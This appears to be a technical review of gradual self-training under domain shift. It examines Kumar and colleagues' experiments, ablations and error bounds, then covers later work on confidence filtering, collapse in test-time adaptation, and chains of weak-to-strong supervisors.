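| Model | logistic regression | small convolutional network | small convolutional network |
| Regularization | weight penalty of 0.02 | dropout and batch normalization | dropout and batch normalization |

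The convolutional network has three layers of filters that scan the image, followed by one linear layer. Adding a layer or changing the number of filters made little difference to the results.

For the version published at a machine learning conference later in 2020, Kumar and colleagues moved the Gaussian data to an appendix and added a fourth data set, Cover Type. The task is to predict the kind of forest at a site from 54 features of the land. They sorted the sites by distance from water, took the nearest 50,000 as the source and the farthest 50,000 as the target, and used the 400,000 in between as intermediate data. The model was a network with two hidden layers, again with dropout and batch normalization. The figures for MNIST and Portraits are the same in both versions.

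Each reported result is the average of five runs, with a 90% confidence interval. The intervals reflect randomness in the starting weights and in training, but not how much the results would change with another data set or another stretch of the same one.

### The value of the intermediate data

Before removing any part of the method, Kumar and colleagues compared it with simpler uses of the same data. The table gives accuracy on the target domain in per cent. The figures for Cover Type and the oracle come from the conference version, which lists gains over the source model, so the table adds those gains to the source model's score.

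| Method | Gaussian | MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, not adapted | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 | 64.3 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Oracle | not given | 91.5 | 92.3 | 79.6 |

All three kinds of self-training ran for the same number of rounds. The pooled version saw the same examples as the gradual one but without their order, and it scored 50 points lower on MNIST. Gradual self-training closed 94% of the gap between the source model and the oracle on MNIST, 50% on Portraits and 45% on Cover Type. The oracle is presumably a classifier that had true labels for the later data.

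### Removing one ingredient at a time

| Variant | Gaussian | MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, from the main comparison | 47.7 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.6 | 62.8 ± 5.0 |
| Soft labels, with regularization | 90.5 ± 1.9 | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 1.8 | 63.2 ± 8.5 |
| Hard labels, without regularization | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 45.8 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 1.0 | 70.7 ± 1.8 |
| Hard labels and regularization | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 2.5 | 82.6 ± 0.8 | 73.5 ± 1.6 |

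The full method scores differently in the ablation than in the main comparison because it starts from a different source model. To isolate what regularization does during self-training, Kumar and colleagues trained the source model without it, then either switched it on for the later rounds or left it off. With this starting model, the full method reached 83.8% on MNIST instead of 87.9%, and 82.6% on Portraits instead of 83.8%, but it did slightly better on the Gaussian data and Cover Type. In the ablation, leaving regularization off lowers accuracy on MNIST from 84% to 46%. In their introduction, Kumar and colleagues report this fall as 88% to 46%, but the 88% comes from the main comparison.

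The change of starting model also complicates comparison with the source model, whose scores in the table's first row come from the main comparison. Kumar and colleagues conclude that both weakened variants still do slightly better than the unadapted model, but they do not report the unregularized source model's accuracy on the target. On Cover Type, the variant without regularization scores about the same as the full method in the main comparison (70.7% versus 70.4%), so the unregularized model may have been a better starting point there.

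The evidence is strongest on MNIST. Each change lowers accuracy by 38 to 40 points, many times the width of the intervals. The two weakened variants achieve only about a quarter of the full method's gain over the source model.

On the Gaussian data, the ablated versions recover much more of the gain, 72% without regularization and 83% with soft labels. The soft-label result fits the earlier calculation that a weight penalty can turn a linear model even when its labels are soft, but its 90.5% accuracy is poor for classes that lie so far apart. This data set also gives the cleanest test of the norm bound, because the weight penalty is the only regularization. It raised accuracy by 14.7 points.

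The results on Portraits are less decisive. Soft labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the intervals for soft and hard labels barely overlap. Removing regularization lowered accuracy by 6.1 points to 76.5%, hardly better than no adaptation. In other runs of the same experiment, the source model alone scored between 74.1% and 77.3%.

On Cover Type, the order of the two variants is reversed. Soft labels gained nothing over the source model, whereas the unregularized model came within three points of the full method. In the conference version, Kumar and colleagues suggest that soft labels may work well on data with more intrinsic uncertainty. Cover Type looks like such a data set, because even the oracle gets one site in five wrong, yet soft labels did no better there. This is weak evidence either way, because the soft-label results varied widely across the five runs, with an interval of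 ± 8.5.

The experiments support combining hard labels with regularization, but they don't show which matters more. They also omit soft labels without regularization. The theory makes its most precise prediction for this combination, that the model should score exactly the same as its source model after any number of rounds. Testing it would have checked the explanation for why the method works, as well as the method itself.

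#### What the two switches changed

The experiment removed dropout and batch normalization from the image networks together, so the 38-point drop in accuracy on MNIST could come from removing either one or both. Kumar and colleagues reported only accuracy and did not measure the distance between any network's decision boundary and the data, so the experiment can't show that the benefit of regularization came from a larger margin.

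The soft labels were the model's own probabilities, without sharpening, and the experiment included no labels between these and hard labels. In Takahashi's calculations, the best degree of hardness depends on the number of rounds. If that is also true here, the best degree may differ between the data sets, since Portraits had 7 intermediate batches and MNIST had 21. Moderately sharpened labels might have matched hard labels on some of the data sets.

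The paper also does not make clear which source model the soft-label runs started from. It describes them as a repeat of the main experiment, which began with a regularized source model. If the soft-label runs did too, their 44.1% accuracy on MNIST should be compared with 87.9% rather than 83.8%, and soft labels lowered accuracy slightly more than the table suggests.

### More data did not replace regularization

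To test whether regularization still matters when data are plentiful, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of images in the version of rotated MNIST where every image turns 3 degrees further in each of twenty rounds. The target domain was the same images at 60 degrees, so the model only had to recognize familiar digits at a new angle.

| | 2,000 images | 5,000 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
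| Source model | 28.3 ± 1.4 | 29.9 ± 2.5 | 33.9 ± 2.6 |
| Without regularization | 55.7 ± 3.9 | 53.6 ± 4.0 | 55.1 ± 3.9 |
| With regularization | 93.1 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 2.4 | 87.4 ± 3.1 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the unregularized model's accuracy, which suggests that its problem was not overfitting to a small sample.

The gap between the two models narrowed from 37 points to 32, but only because the regularized model got worse. Kumar and colleagues do not explain this fall, which is larger than the intervals can easily account for. Denser data may leave the boundary less room to move, as in the earlier example of inputs spaced evenly along a line. The model may also have had more time to fit the wrong pseudo-labels, since 20,000 images meant ten times as many gradient steps per round as 2,000 if the number of passes stayed fixed. Separating these two causes would take a run with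 more images but the same number of steps.

The task is also easier than the main MNIST experiment because the network sees every image at every angle, so it can carry a digit's label forward from one round to the next. This is why the regularized scores are higher here. More data could have a different effect where new examples keep arriving, as on Portraits. The paper has no comparable test for Portraits, where the supply of photographs is limited anyway.

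### Filtering, batch size and length of training

Kumar and colleagues repeated the main comparison without the filter for low-confidence examples, with batches of 1,000 instead of 2,000, and, on Portraits, with 50% more passes through each batch.

| Change to the main experiment | MNIST, source model | MNIST, gradual | Portraits, source model | Portraits, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 87.9 | 75.3 | 83.8 |
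| No confidence filter | 30.5 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Batches of 1,000 | 35.6 | 90.4 | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| 50% more passes | not run | not run | 77.3 | 83.9 |

The filter raised accuracy by 7.6 points on MNIST and 2.1 on Portraits. The MNIST gain is substantial, but much smaller than the 38 to 40 points lost without regularization or hard labels. Smaller batches doubled the number of rounds without lowering accuracy, although in the theoretical bound the error can at least double with every round.

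On Portraits, training for 50% more passes raised the accuracy of self-training directly on the target from 76.9% to 80.7%, while gradual self-training hardly changed. This narrowed the gap between them from seven points to three. The gradual method's lead in the main comparison therefore depends partly on the training length, which Kumar and colleagues chose using source data, where they could not have seen this effect.

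The filter and batch size don't affect the source model's training, yet its MNIST accuracy in this table ranges from 30.5% to 35.6%, and the 90% intervals at those two extremes do not overlap. A difference of a few points between two experiments could therefore be chance, even where the intervals look narrow. The main MNIST effects are far too large for this to matter, but the 2.5-point drop from using soft labels on Portraits could be chance.

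### Two drifts that defeat the full method

In the mixed-digits experiment, images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees gradually replaced upright ones. Twenty rounds of gradual self-training on these mixtures barely improved accuracy on the rotated digits, from the source model's 31.9% to 33.5 ± 1.5%. Self-training directly on the target reached 33.0 ± 2.2%. When the rotation angle increased steadily instead, gradual self-training reached 87.9%.

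Gradual self-training failed on real data in a longer run on Portraits. Kumar and colleagues kept the first 2,000 photographs as the source but extended the intermediate data from 14,000 to 20,000 photographs, which adds three batches, and took the next 2,000 as the target. The accuracy of gradual self-training fell to 60.6 ± 1.4%. This was still higher than the accuracy of self-training on the target (56.5%) or on the pooled data (57.4%), but all three are close to the 50% expected from guessing on evenly divided classes.

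It is unknown why accuracy dropped by 23 points over three more batches. Mistakes may have accumulated from round to round, or the later photographs may contain an abrupt change of the kind that defeats the method on the mixed digits. The changing proportion of women may also have contributed. Measuring accuracy after every batch would show whether the decline was sudden or steady. The run used both regularization and hard pseudo-labels, so its failure does not contradict the ablation results. It does show that using both does not guarantee high accuracy, since the 83.8% was measured on a part of the century that happened to suit the method.

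### Later experiments

Wang and colleagues reran gradual self-training with the original code on rotated MNIST, Portraits, Cover Type and a new data set, Color-Shift MNIST, in which the digits' pixel values change instead of their angle. To test their error bound, they varied the number of domains and the number of examples in each. They left dropout and batch normalization on throughout, so the rerun extends the main comparison but does not repeat the ablation.

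Later methods have mostly adopted regularization and hard pseudo-labels without testing them again. He and colleagues write the self-training objective for pseudo-labels in general and describe hard labelling as a small modification of the loss that is sometimes used in practice. On rotated MNIST, that modification had raised accuracy by 40 points. *GDO* (Wang and Huang, 2025) and *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, which has the same lead authors and most of the same results, define pseudo-labels as hard from the start and build dropout and batch normalization into every network. Both papers propose shifting the training weight gradually from one domain to the next. Their ablations vary the number of domains, and the later paper also varies the weight schedule. With only a source and a target domain, raising the weight in equal steps gave 88.1% accuracy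 on rotated MNIST and 85.3% on Portraits, compared with 84.1% and 84.7% for a constant weight.

Wang and Huang's objective combines a loss on hard labels, a term that rewards a clear lead for the top class, a term that keeps the new model's probabilities close to the old model's, and a penalty on how fast the output changes as the input moves. The quantity penalized by the last term is close to the one that the bound $R$ limits in the theory. They do not report an ablation that removes these terms one at a time. It would have been much more informative, because it would have tested the margin argument directly in a neural network.

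The comparisons in the two later papers don't independently replicate the original results. Both papers list gradual self-training at 83.8% on rotated MNIST, 82.6% on Portraits and 73.5% on Cover Type. These figures match the bottom row of the original ablation to the decimal, which suggests they were copied. However, the later papers rotate the digits to only 45 degrees instead of 60, which makes the task much easier. Their method reached 81.5% at 45 degrees with no intermediate domains, whereas direct self-training reached 33% at 60 degrees. Their headline score of 97.6% on rotated MNIST therefore isn't comparable to the 83.8%, which was measured at 60 degrees.

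*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting* includes new measurements of gradual self-training on larger networks. The test data are CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 colour-image sets with noise, blur, fog and other kinds of damage added. The table gives the average error at the highest level of damage, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
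| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| BN-1 | 20.4% | 35.4% |
| Gradual self-training | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| Dynamic weighting | 15.5% | 25.8% |

The BN-1 baseline recomputes the batch-normalization statistics on the new images and leaves the learned weights unchanged. It beat gradual self-training by almost eight points on CIFAR-10-C and came within about two points of it on CIFAR-100-C. Batch normalization handles damage to image quality well, but rotation may be different. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect of regularization in the original ablation to a wider margin, because batch normalization, one of the two regularizers Kumar and colleagues switched off, can adapt a network by itself.

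None of these later papers compares hard with soft labels under gradual shift, or turns regularization off. The evidence for using hard labels and regularization in neural networks still comes mainly from the 2020 ablation, which used three small networks and five runs of each variant.

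## When self-training corrects its errors and when it multiplies them

Gradual self-training fell to 60.6% on the longer run through Portraits even though it used both regularization and hard labels. These make a model move with the data, but they do not determine what happens to the wrong pseudo-labels in every real batch. Some errors are self-correcting, meaning the next round of training reduces them. Others are self-reinforcing, because the next model learns them as if they were true and keeps or enlarges them.

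Kumar and colleagues analysed three situations, each with a norm bound and unlimited data. The loss grows slowly when the data do not drift, and it can roughly double every second shift when the drift is unfavourable. When the classes are round clouds that stay apart, the loss returns to its best possible value in every round. All three situations have a norm bound, so the difference must come from the data and the starting model.

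### Repeated rounds on data that do not drift

Suppose every batch comes from the same distribution and the source model has a ramp loss of $\alpha_0$. The one-step bound allows the loss to double in each round even when the shift size is zero, so a starting loss of 1% could pass 100% after seven rounds. Kumar and colleagues prove a much lower limit of $(T+1)\,\alpha_0$ after $T$ rounds, which is 11% after ten rounds in this example.

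The proof uses the unlabeled loss $U$, which measures how many points lie near the boundary. If $L$ is the ramp loss on the true labels and $\theta'$ is the result of self-training $\theta$, then

$$L(\theta') \;\le\; L(\theta) + U(\theta).$$

On each point, the new model's loss on the true label is at most its loss on the pseudo-label plus the old model's loss on the true label. If the old model is wrong, its loss is already 1, the ramp loss's maximum, so the inequality holds. If the old model is right, the pseudo-label is the true label, so the new model's loss is the same on both. Averaged over all points, the new model's loss on the pseudo-labels is at most $U(\theta)$, because training could have kept the old model.

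The unlabeled loss starts at or below $\alpha_0$, since a model's score for its own label is never lower than its score for the true one. Self-training cannot raise this loss while the data stay the same, so each round adds at most $\alpha_0$ to the error. If the unlabeled loss reaches zero, no point lies inside the margin, and every later model must label all the data as the current one does, so the errors stop growing but are never corrected.

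One round can increase the loss by almost the full allowance. Suppose half of the data, all negative, lie at −10 on a line. Of the positive points, 1% of the data lie at 0, another 0.9% at 1, and the rest at 10. With $R=1$, a model with its boundary just to the right of 0 misclassifies only the points at 0, so its loss is about 1%. It labels them negative and the points at 1 positive. No permitted boundary can give both groups a margin of 1, because they are only one unit apart. Training fits the larger group at the expense of the smaller and moves the boundary to 1 or beyond. The loss rises to 1.9%, whereas without retraining it would have stayed at 1%. (The published proof gives the new constant as $+1$, which would correct every error, but the minimizer is $-1$.)

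### A drift that doubles the error

Under a shift, the unlabeled loss can still only fall during a round, but between rounds the drift can move new points to the decision boundary. Kumar and colleagues use this to construct an example in which the error grows exponentially. In a slightly modified version of it, the negative half of the data stays at −10, while the positive half has 1% of all the data at −0.49 and 49% at 1. The source model scores each point by its position, so its boundary is at 0 and it misclassifies only the 1% at −0.49.

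The drift now moves the positive points in groups. At each odd-numbered shift, a new group moves from 1 to 0.5, and at the next shift it moves to −0.49, where the earlier errors are. The first group is 0.5% of the data, and each later group is twice as large as the one before. The model retrains after every shift.

| Shift | Share at −0.49, labelled wrongly | Share at 0.5, labelled rightly | Loss on pseudo-labels, boundary at 0 | Loss on pseudo-labels, boundary at −5 | Error after the next shift |
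|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.76% | 1.00% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.27% | 1.50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2% | 2.28% | 2.50% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 4.5% | 4% | 4.30% | 4.50% | 8.5% |
| 9 | 8.5% | 8% | 8.34% | 8.50% | 16.5% |
| 11 | 16.5% | 16% | 16.42% | 16.50% | 32.5% |

A boundary at −5 classifies every point in all the domains correctly. But it contradicts the pseudo-labels at −0.49, and each mismatch adds 1 to the loss. Keeping the boundary at 0 leaves both groups inside the margin and adds about 0.5 for each, so the loss is slightly lower every time. The boundary stays at 0 through the first eleven retrainings. At the twelfth it moves to 0.51, further from the correct position, without changing any prediction. By then two thirds of the positive class have the wrong label.

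Retraining corrects the errors when the correctly labelled points at 0.5 amount to more than 98% of the wrongly labelled ones at −0.49, which never happens in the table. If the first group had been 1% of the data instead of 0.5%, the first retraining would have moved the boundary to the left of −0.49 and permanently removed every error. A larger drift would have helped.

(In the original example, the wrongly labelled points lie at −0.1. There the right boundary is already the cheaper one at the first shift, 1.00% against 1.15%, so self-training would escape. At −0.49 the argument holds for all twelve shifts, and the longest move, 0.99, is still below the limit of $1/R = 1$.)

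Several features make this a worst case. The groups have to grow at just the right rate, which there is no reason to expect of real drift. The source model is also worse than it needs to be, since a model with zero loss on the source data exists. And the unadapted source model would make exactly the same errors, so self-training here neither repairs nor adds to the damage from the drift. Still, Kumar and colleagues conclude that any bound that grows more slowly than exponentially requires either further assumptions about the data or a different algorithm. But Wang and colleagues proved a bound for the same algorithm, under milder assumptions, that adds only an amount proportional to the number of shifts and their average size. Their bound is consistent with this example because it measures each shift by an average over all the moves, and that average increases as the groups grow.

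Two warning signs in the example can be measured without true labels, though the self-training objective uses neither. The unlabeled loss before retraining rises from 0.76% to 16.42%, and the share of points that the model classifies as positive falls from 49% to 17.5%. If the class proportions are known to be stable, the drop in positive predictions is enough to detect the failure.

### Round classes that stay apart

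In the third construction, each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. The classes are equally common, with centres at $\mu_t$ and $-\mu_t$. Each centre stays at least $B$ from the origin and moves by at most $B/4$ per domain. The clouds may overlap, so even the best classifier can make errors. Its weight vector is $w_t^* = \mu_t/\|\mu_t\|_2$, which points towards the positive centre, and it has no constant term.

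Each round chooses the weights with the lowest unlabeled loss among those close to the previous ones:

$$w_t = \arg\min_{\|w\|_2 \le 1,\;\; \|w - w_{t-1}\|_2 \le 1/2} \; \mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(|w^\top x|\big),$$

where $\phi$ can be the ramp, hinge or logistic loss. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the first weights lie within a distance of 1/4 of the best direction, then $w_t = w_t^*$ in every later domain. For weights of length 1, that allows an initial error of about 14 degrees, and the first round removes all of it.

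When the centre moves, the best direction shifts by a distance of at most 1/4. The old weights are therefore within 1/2 of the new best direction, so the search region includes it. It remains to show that no other weights in that region have a lower unlabeled loss. Lengthening the weights always lowers the loss, so only weights of length 1 matter.

To compare $w^*$ with another classifier $w$, the proof pairs each point with its mirror image across the line halfway between their two directions. $w$ gives each point the score that $w^*$ gives its mirror image. Within each pair, the two classifiers therefore assign the same two scores, but to opposite points. The better classifier gives the more confident score to the more common point.

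For instance, suppose the positive centre is $(1,0)$, each cloud has a variance of 0.5 in every direction, and the rival points 40 degrees away from $w^* = (1,0)$. We pair the point $(1,0)$ with its mirror image $(0.77, 0.64)$.

| | Relative density | Score under $w^*$ | Score under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1.02 | 1 | 0.77 |
| $(0.77,0.64)$ | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1 |

The first point is about one and a half times as common, so $w^*$ has the lower loss on the pair. It also has the lower loss on every other pair. A point on the same side of the line as the centre is near one centre and far from the other, while its mirror image is at intermediate distances from both. The squared distances to the two centres have the same sum for both points, and because the exponential function is convex, the point with the more unequal distances has the higher density.

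If each class is Gaussian, a group of positive points can't break away and settle just across the boundary, because each class's density falls smoothly and symmetrically around its centre.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in the theorem. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the unlabeled loss in a small region, but self-training with pseudo-labels is known only to keep that loss from rising, so it could stop somewhere else. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, equal classes and round clouds. Gradual self-training still reached about 99% accuracy on their synthetic data, where the clouds are not round. That result is encouraging but covers only one kind of drift.

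### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The theorem needs the restriction to nearby weights. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every prediction but leaves $|w^\top x|$ unchanged, so a classifier that gets every label backwards has the same unlabeled loss as its correct counterpart. Self-training can find the clusters in the data, but only the starting model determines which label each cluster gets.

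The labels stay correct as long as each cluster can be followed from one domain to the next. For example, two clusters could circle the origin in steps of 14 degrees and trade places after thirteen domains. The source classifier would then be wrong about almost everything, while the theorem's procedure would be as accurate as possible. If the clusters instead traded places by moving straight through each other, they would approach, merge and separate, just as they would if they met and turned back. No algorithm could tell from the inputs alone whether the labels had changed sides, which is why the theorem requires the centres to stay farther apart than the size of a step.

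Class proportions matter for a similar reason. The theorem places the origin halfway between the class centres. When the classes are equally common, an algorithm can find this point by averaging all the inputs. If 80% of the examples were positive, the average would lie six tenths of the way from the midpoint to the positive centre, and a boundary through it would cut off a large part of the positive class. In Takahashi's model, unequal proportions did great harm even when they stayed constant. Changing proportions are worse, because a drift of both classes and a change in their shares can move the average in the same way.

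### A good enough start

The outcome also depends on the starting model when there is only one large shift. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied a source domain in which a feature such as colour correlates with the label, and a target domain in which it is unrelated to the label. A classifier trained on the source relies partly on colour, and they asked whether self-training on the unlabelled target removes that reliance.

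The analysis minimizes a loss close to entropy, $\exp(-|z|)$ for a score $z$, and rescales the weights to length 1 after each step. In this setting, entropy minimization and hard-label self-training coincide. In the target domain, the spurious feature only adds random noise to the score that an example gets from its true features, and that score determines whether the noise raises or lowers the loss.

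If the true features give a score of 3, noise from colour with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.081, so training reduces the weight on colour. If they give a score of 0, the same noise moves the total score away from zero in either direction. This lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.52, so training increases the weight on colour. The model therefore improves only if the confident examples outweigh the doubtful ones.

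Chen and colleagues prove that self-training shrinks the weight on a spurious feature such as colour to zero if the true features form well-separated, smooth clusters and the source classifier is already fairly accurate and does not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. High average confidence is not enough, because when the classifier is extremely confident on most examples, their gradient is almost zero, and a small group of uncertain examples can increase the weight on colour. The proof therefore needs some examples with intermediate confidence.

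They tested the accuracy condition with neural networks on four image tasks. In the first, a digit's colour matched its class in 95% of the source images. The second raised this to 97%, which made the source model rely more on colour. The third used two groups of digits, and the fourth used photographs of celebrities in which hair colour predicted gender perfectly in the source data.

| Task | Source model on the target | After self-training |
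|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, colour matches in 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour matches in 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Two groups of digits | 94% | 96% |
| Celebrity photographs | 81% | 88% |

Raising the correlation by two percentage points turned a nine-point gain from self-training into a five-point loss. For this task, self-training goes from hurting to helping somewhere between 72% and 82% initial accuracy, though the figures would differ for other data. Even in a successful run, on 10,000 test images with two groups of digits, self-training corrected 349 predictions but made 86 correct ones wrong. The celebrity experiment also kept training on the labelled source photographs, so it does not show how well self-training works without them.

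A gradual path helps because each step starts from a model that is already fairly accurate on the new data. On rotated digits, the source model is a poor start at 60 degrees but a good one at a few degrees, and the model adapted there is accurate a few degrees further on. But if any model in the sequence drops below the turning point, later rounds of self-training multiply its errors.

### Filtering by confidence

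The simplest safeguard is to train only on the model's most confident pseudo-labels, which would stop the unlucky drift at the first shift. Dropping the least confident tenth of the batch removes both groups inside the margin, which together make up only 1.5% of the data, and leaves a wide gap between −10 and 1. Training with the logistic loss then puts the boundary at about −4.4, which is correct for every later domain. The hinge and ramp losses would not guarantee this, because the old boundary at 0 already has zero loss on the remaining points.

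A filter can keep predictions above a fixed confidence level or keep a fixed share of the batch. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) used a fixed level of 0.968, found by a parameter search on small images. This filter made training more stable on the harder tasks but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the others. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) recommends filtering because uncertain predictions, which are the most likely to be wrong, also produce the largest gradients under cross-entropy. It warns, however, that one fixed level is not enough for a sequence of several domains.

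In the unlucky example with $R=1$, the model gives its labels a probability of only 0.73 for positive points at 1, but almost 1 for negative points at −10. A confidence threshold of 0.968 would reject every positive point and keep every negative one, so the next model could label everything negative. Accepting a fixed 90% of each batch avoids this in the example, but it would accept 90% even if half of the labels were wrong. Both settings are hard to choose without labels, and *Your Classifier can Secretly Suffice Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2021) found self-training sensitive to both.

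*Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) gives the first theoretical justification for filters that keep a fixed share of the pseudo-labels. Its bound separates two effects that earlier bounds combined, the harm from ignoring rejected inputs (coverage) and the error rate among accepted pseudo-labels. A stricter filter increases the first and reduces the second. Keeping a fixed share sets the coverage directly, which a fixed confidence level does not.

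They prove that both costs accumulate only logarithmically over the rounds under conditions they call mild. With logarithmic growth, going from 8 to 16 rounds adds about as much as going from 4 to 8. Each round therefore has to contribute less than the one before, which is a strong requirement when the drift continues at a steady pace. The error rate among accepted labels stays under control if the model's confidence is calibrated or if few points lie near the boundary, but the unlucky drift violates the second condition more severely with every pair of shifts.

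Calibration is also doubtful under shift. *Improving Self-Training Under Distribution Shifts via Anchored Confidence with Theoretical Guarantees* attributes many failures of self-training to a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. Its method smooths the pseudo-labels with an average of the model's predictions over time, which reduces the effect of sudden changes in those predictions. If the predictions drifted steadily in the wrong direction, the average would follow them with a delay.

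### Renewing the labels during training

Gradual self-training labels a whole batch once and then trains on those labels for many passes. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* labels each small batch just before using it, so later labels benefit from what the model has already learned. The paper says the fresh labels prevent errors from building up, but its ablations don't compare them with labels fixed in advance.

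Chen and colleagues offer somewhat more direct evidence. In their experiments, entropy minimization, which updates the labels at every step, could reach better accuracy than pseudo-labelling in the same computing time. They suggest using more rounds of pseudo-labelling, with fewer passes over the data in each.

Relabelling helps only if the model first moves in a useful direction. Under the unlucky drift, the boundary at 0 already gives the lowest ramp loss, so relabelling would produce the same labels every time.

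### Collapse and resets

The most extreme self-reinforcing error is collapse, in which a model gives nearly all inputs the same few labels. Self-training can collapse because its loss on unlabeled data does not penalize this outcome. Researchers see it mostly in continual test-time adaptation, where a deployed model adapts to each incoming batch with no labels and usually no access to the source data.

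Tent, a standard method of this kind, minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions on each batch. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports Tent's error as it adapted to fifteen kinds of image damage in turn. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the error was 37.2% on the first kind, 71.1% on the tenth and 90.4% on the last, where the unadapted network's error was 41.2%. Tent did worse than the unadapted network on every kind from the sixth onwards. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, and with a different network, Tent did not collapse. Its error on the last kind was 24.9%, compared with 30.3% for the unadapted network.

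Other recent results are also mixed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images without resetting the models and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. But *CTTA-T* (2025) found that every existing method it tested on difficult question-answering texts collapsed over long sequences. A stream of 256 batches is short for a deployed system, so the stable result doesn't rule out a later collapse. The experiments also differ in length, number of classes and type of data, so we can't tell from them which of these causes collapse.

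The usual remedy is to return to the source model. RDumb resets all parameters at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) shows that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, because the reset also discards everything useful the model has learned. The paper's method resets only when a warning sign appears.

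Their warning sign measures how concentrated the predictions in a batch are. It takes the average score for each class, turns the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and calculates

$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c.$$

With ten classes, $\mathcal{C}$ is about −2.3 when the average prediction is spread evenly and 0 when it falls on a single class. When $\mathcal{C}$ rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels begins, and it resets more layers the larger the excess. On a benchmark where one kind of corruption fades as another emerges, $\mathcal{C}$ had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy (presumably in absolute value, since a higher $\mathcal{C}$ signals danger). Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the previous best method on the hardest version of that benchmark.

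The measure would also have risen under the unlucky drift, where the share of positive predictions fell to 17.5%. It can't detect when two classes swap places, because their shares stay the same. It could also raise a false alarm when the true proportions change, as they do on Portraits.

Other methods keep the model close to the source model. Lim and colleagues describe several that average the current weights with the source weights, restore random parameters to their source values, or penalize changes to the parameters that mattered most. All of them rely on the source model still being a reasonable starting point. That makes sense when image damage comes and goes, but much less when the data drifts steadily away from the source. A reset at 60 degrees of rotation would return the model to 32% accuracy, from which self-training barely recovers.

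Keeping the labelled source data can be more useful than keeping the source weights if the rule that connects inputs to labels has not changed. Under the unlucky drift, if the first round of training also includes the source data with their true labels, weighted equally with the new batch, the boundary at 0 has a total loss of 1.76%, against 1.00% for the boundary at −5, so the model corrects itself at once. If the rule changes during the drift, the old labels contradict the new data, and the model has to stop using them at some point without any label to show when.

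## What carries over to supervisors who pass labels along a chain

In gradual self-training, a model's only supervisor is its own earlier version. Labels can also pass along a chain of different models, where only model 1 learns from human labels. Model 1 labels data for model 2, a more capable model, which then labels harder data for model 3. AI developers are interested in such chains because they may have to train systems whose work people cannot reliably check. An old proposal is for people to supervise a model only slightly more capable than they are, for that model to help supervise the next, and so on.

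Each link of the chain is a case of weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the experiment that most later work follows. They worked at OpenAI with language models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family, all already pretrained on large amounts of text. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. It learned a task from true labels and then labelled fresh examples, and a larger model trained on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trained on true labels, to show how well it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

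$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{supervisor's score}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the same model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, even students of the weakest supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

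### Matching the parts of the theory

| Gradual self-training | Chain of supervisors | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shift size $\rho$, the farthest any input moves | How much harder the questions get at each link | Difficulty is not a distance between inputs |
| Margin around the boundary | The supervisor's confidence on questions it gets right | It can be confidently wrong on harder questions |
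| Hard pseudo-label | A firm verdict | None for a single link |
| Regularizer | Early stopping, weight penalties, a loss that favours the student's own answers | It pulls towards what the student learned in pretraining, which may be wrong |
| Confidence filter | Abstaining on doubtful questions | The rejected questions are mostly the hard ones |

Part of the one-step bound survives the change. Kumar and colleagues used the shift size only to limit the share of wrong pseudo-labels. The rest of their proof does not depend on where the wrong labels come from. If a supervisor labels a share $e$ of the new examples wrongly, and the student minimizes the ramp loss on hard verdicts, then up to sampling error

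$$L_r(\text{student}) \le 2e + \alpha^*,$$

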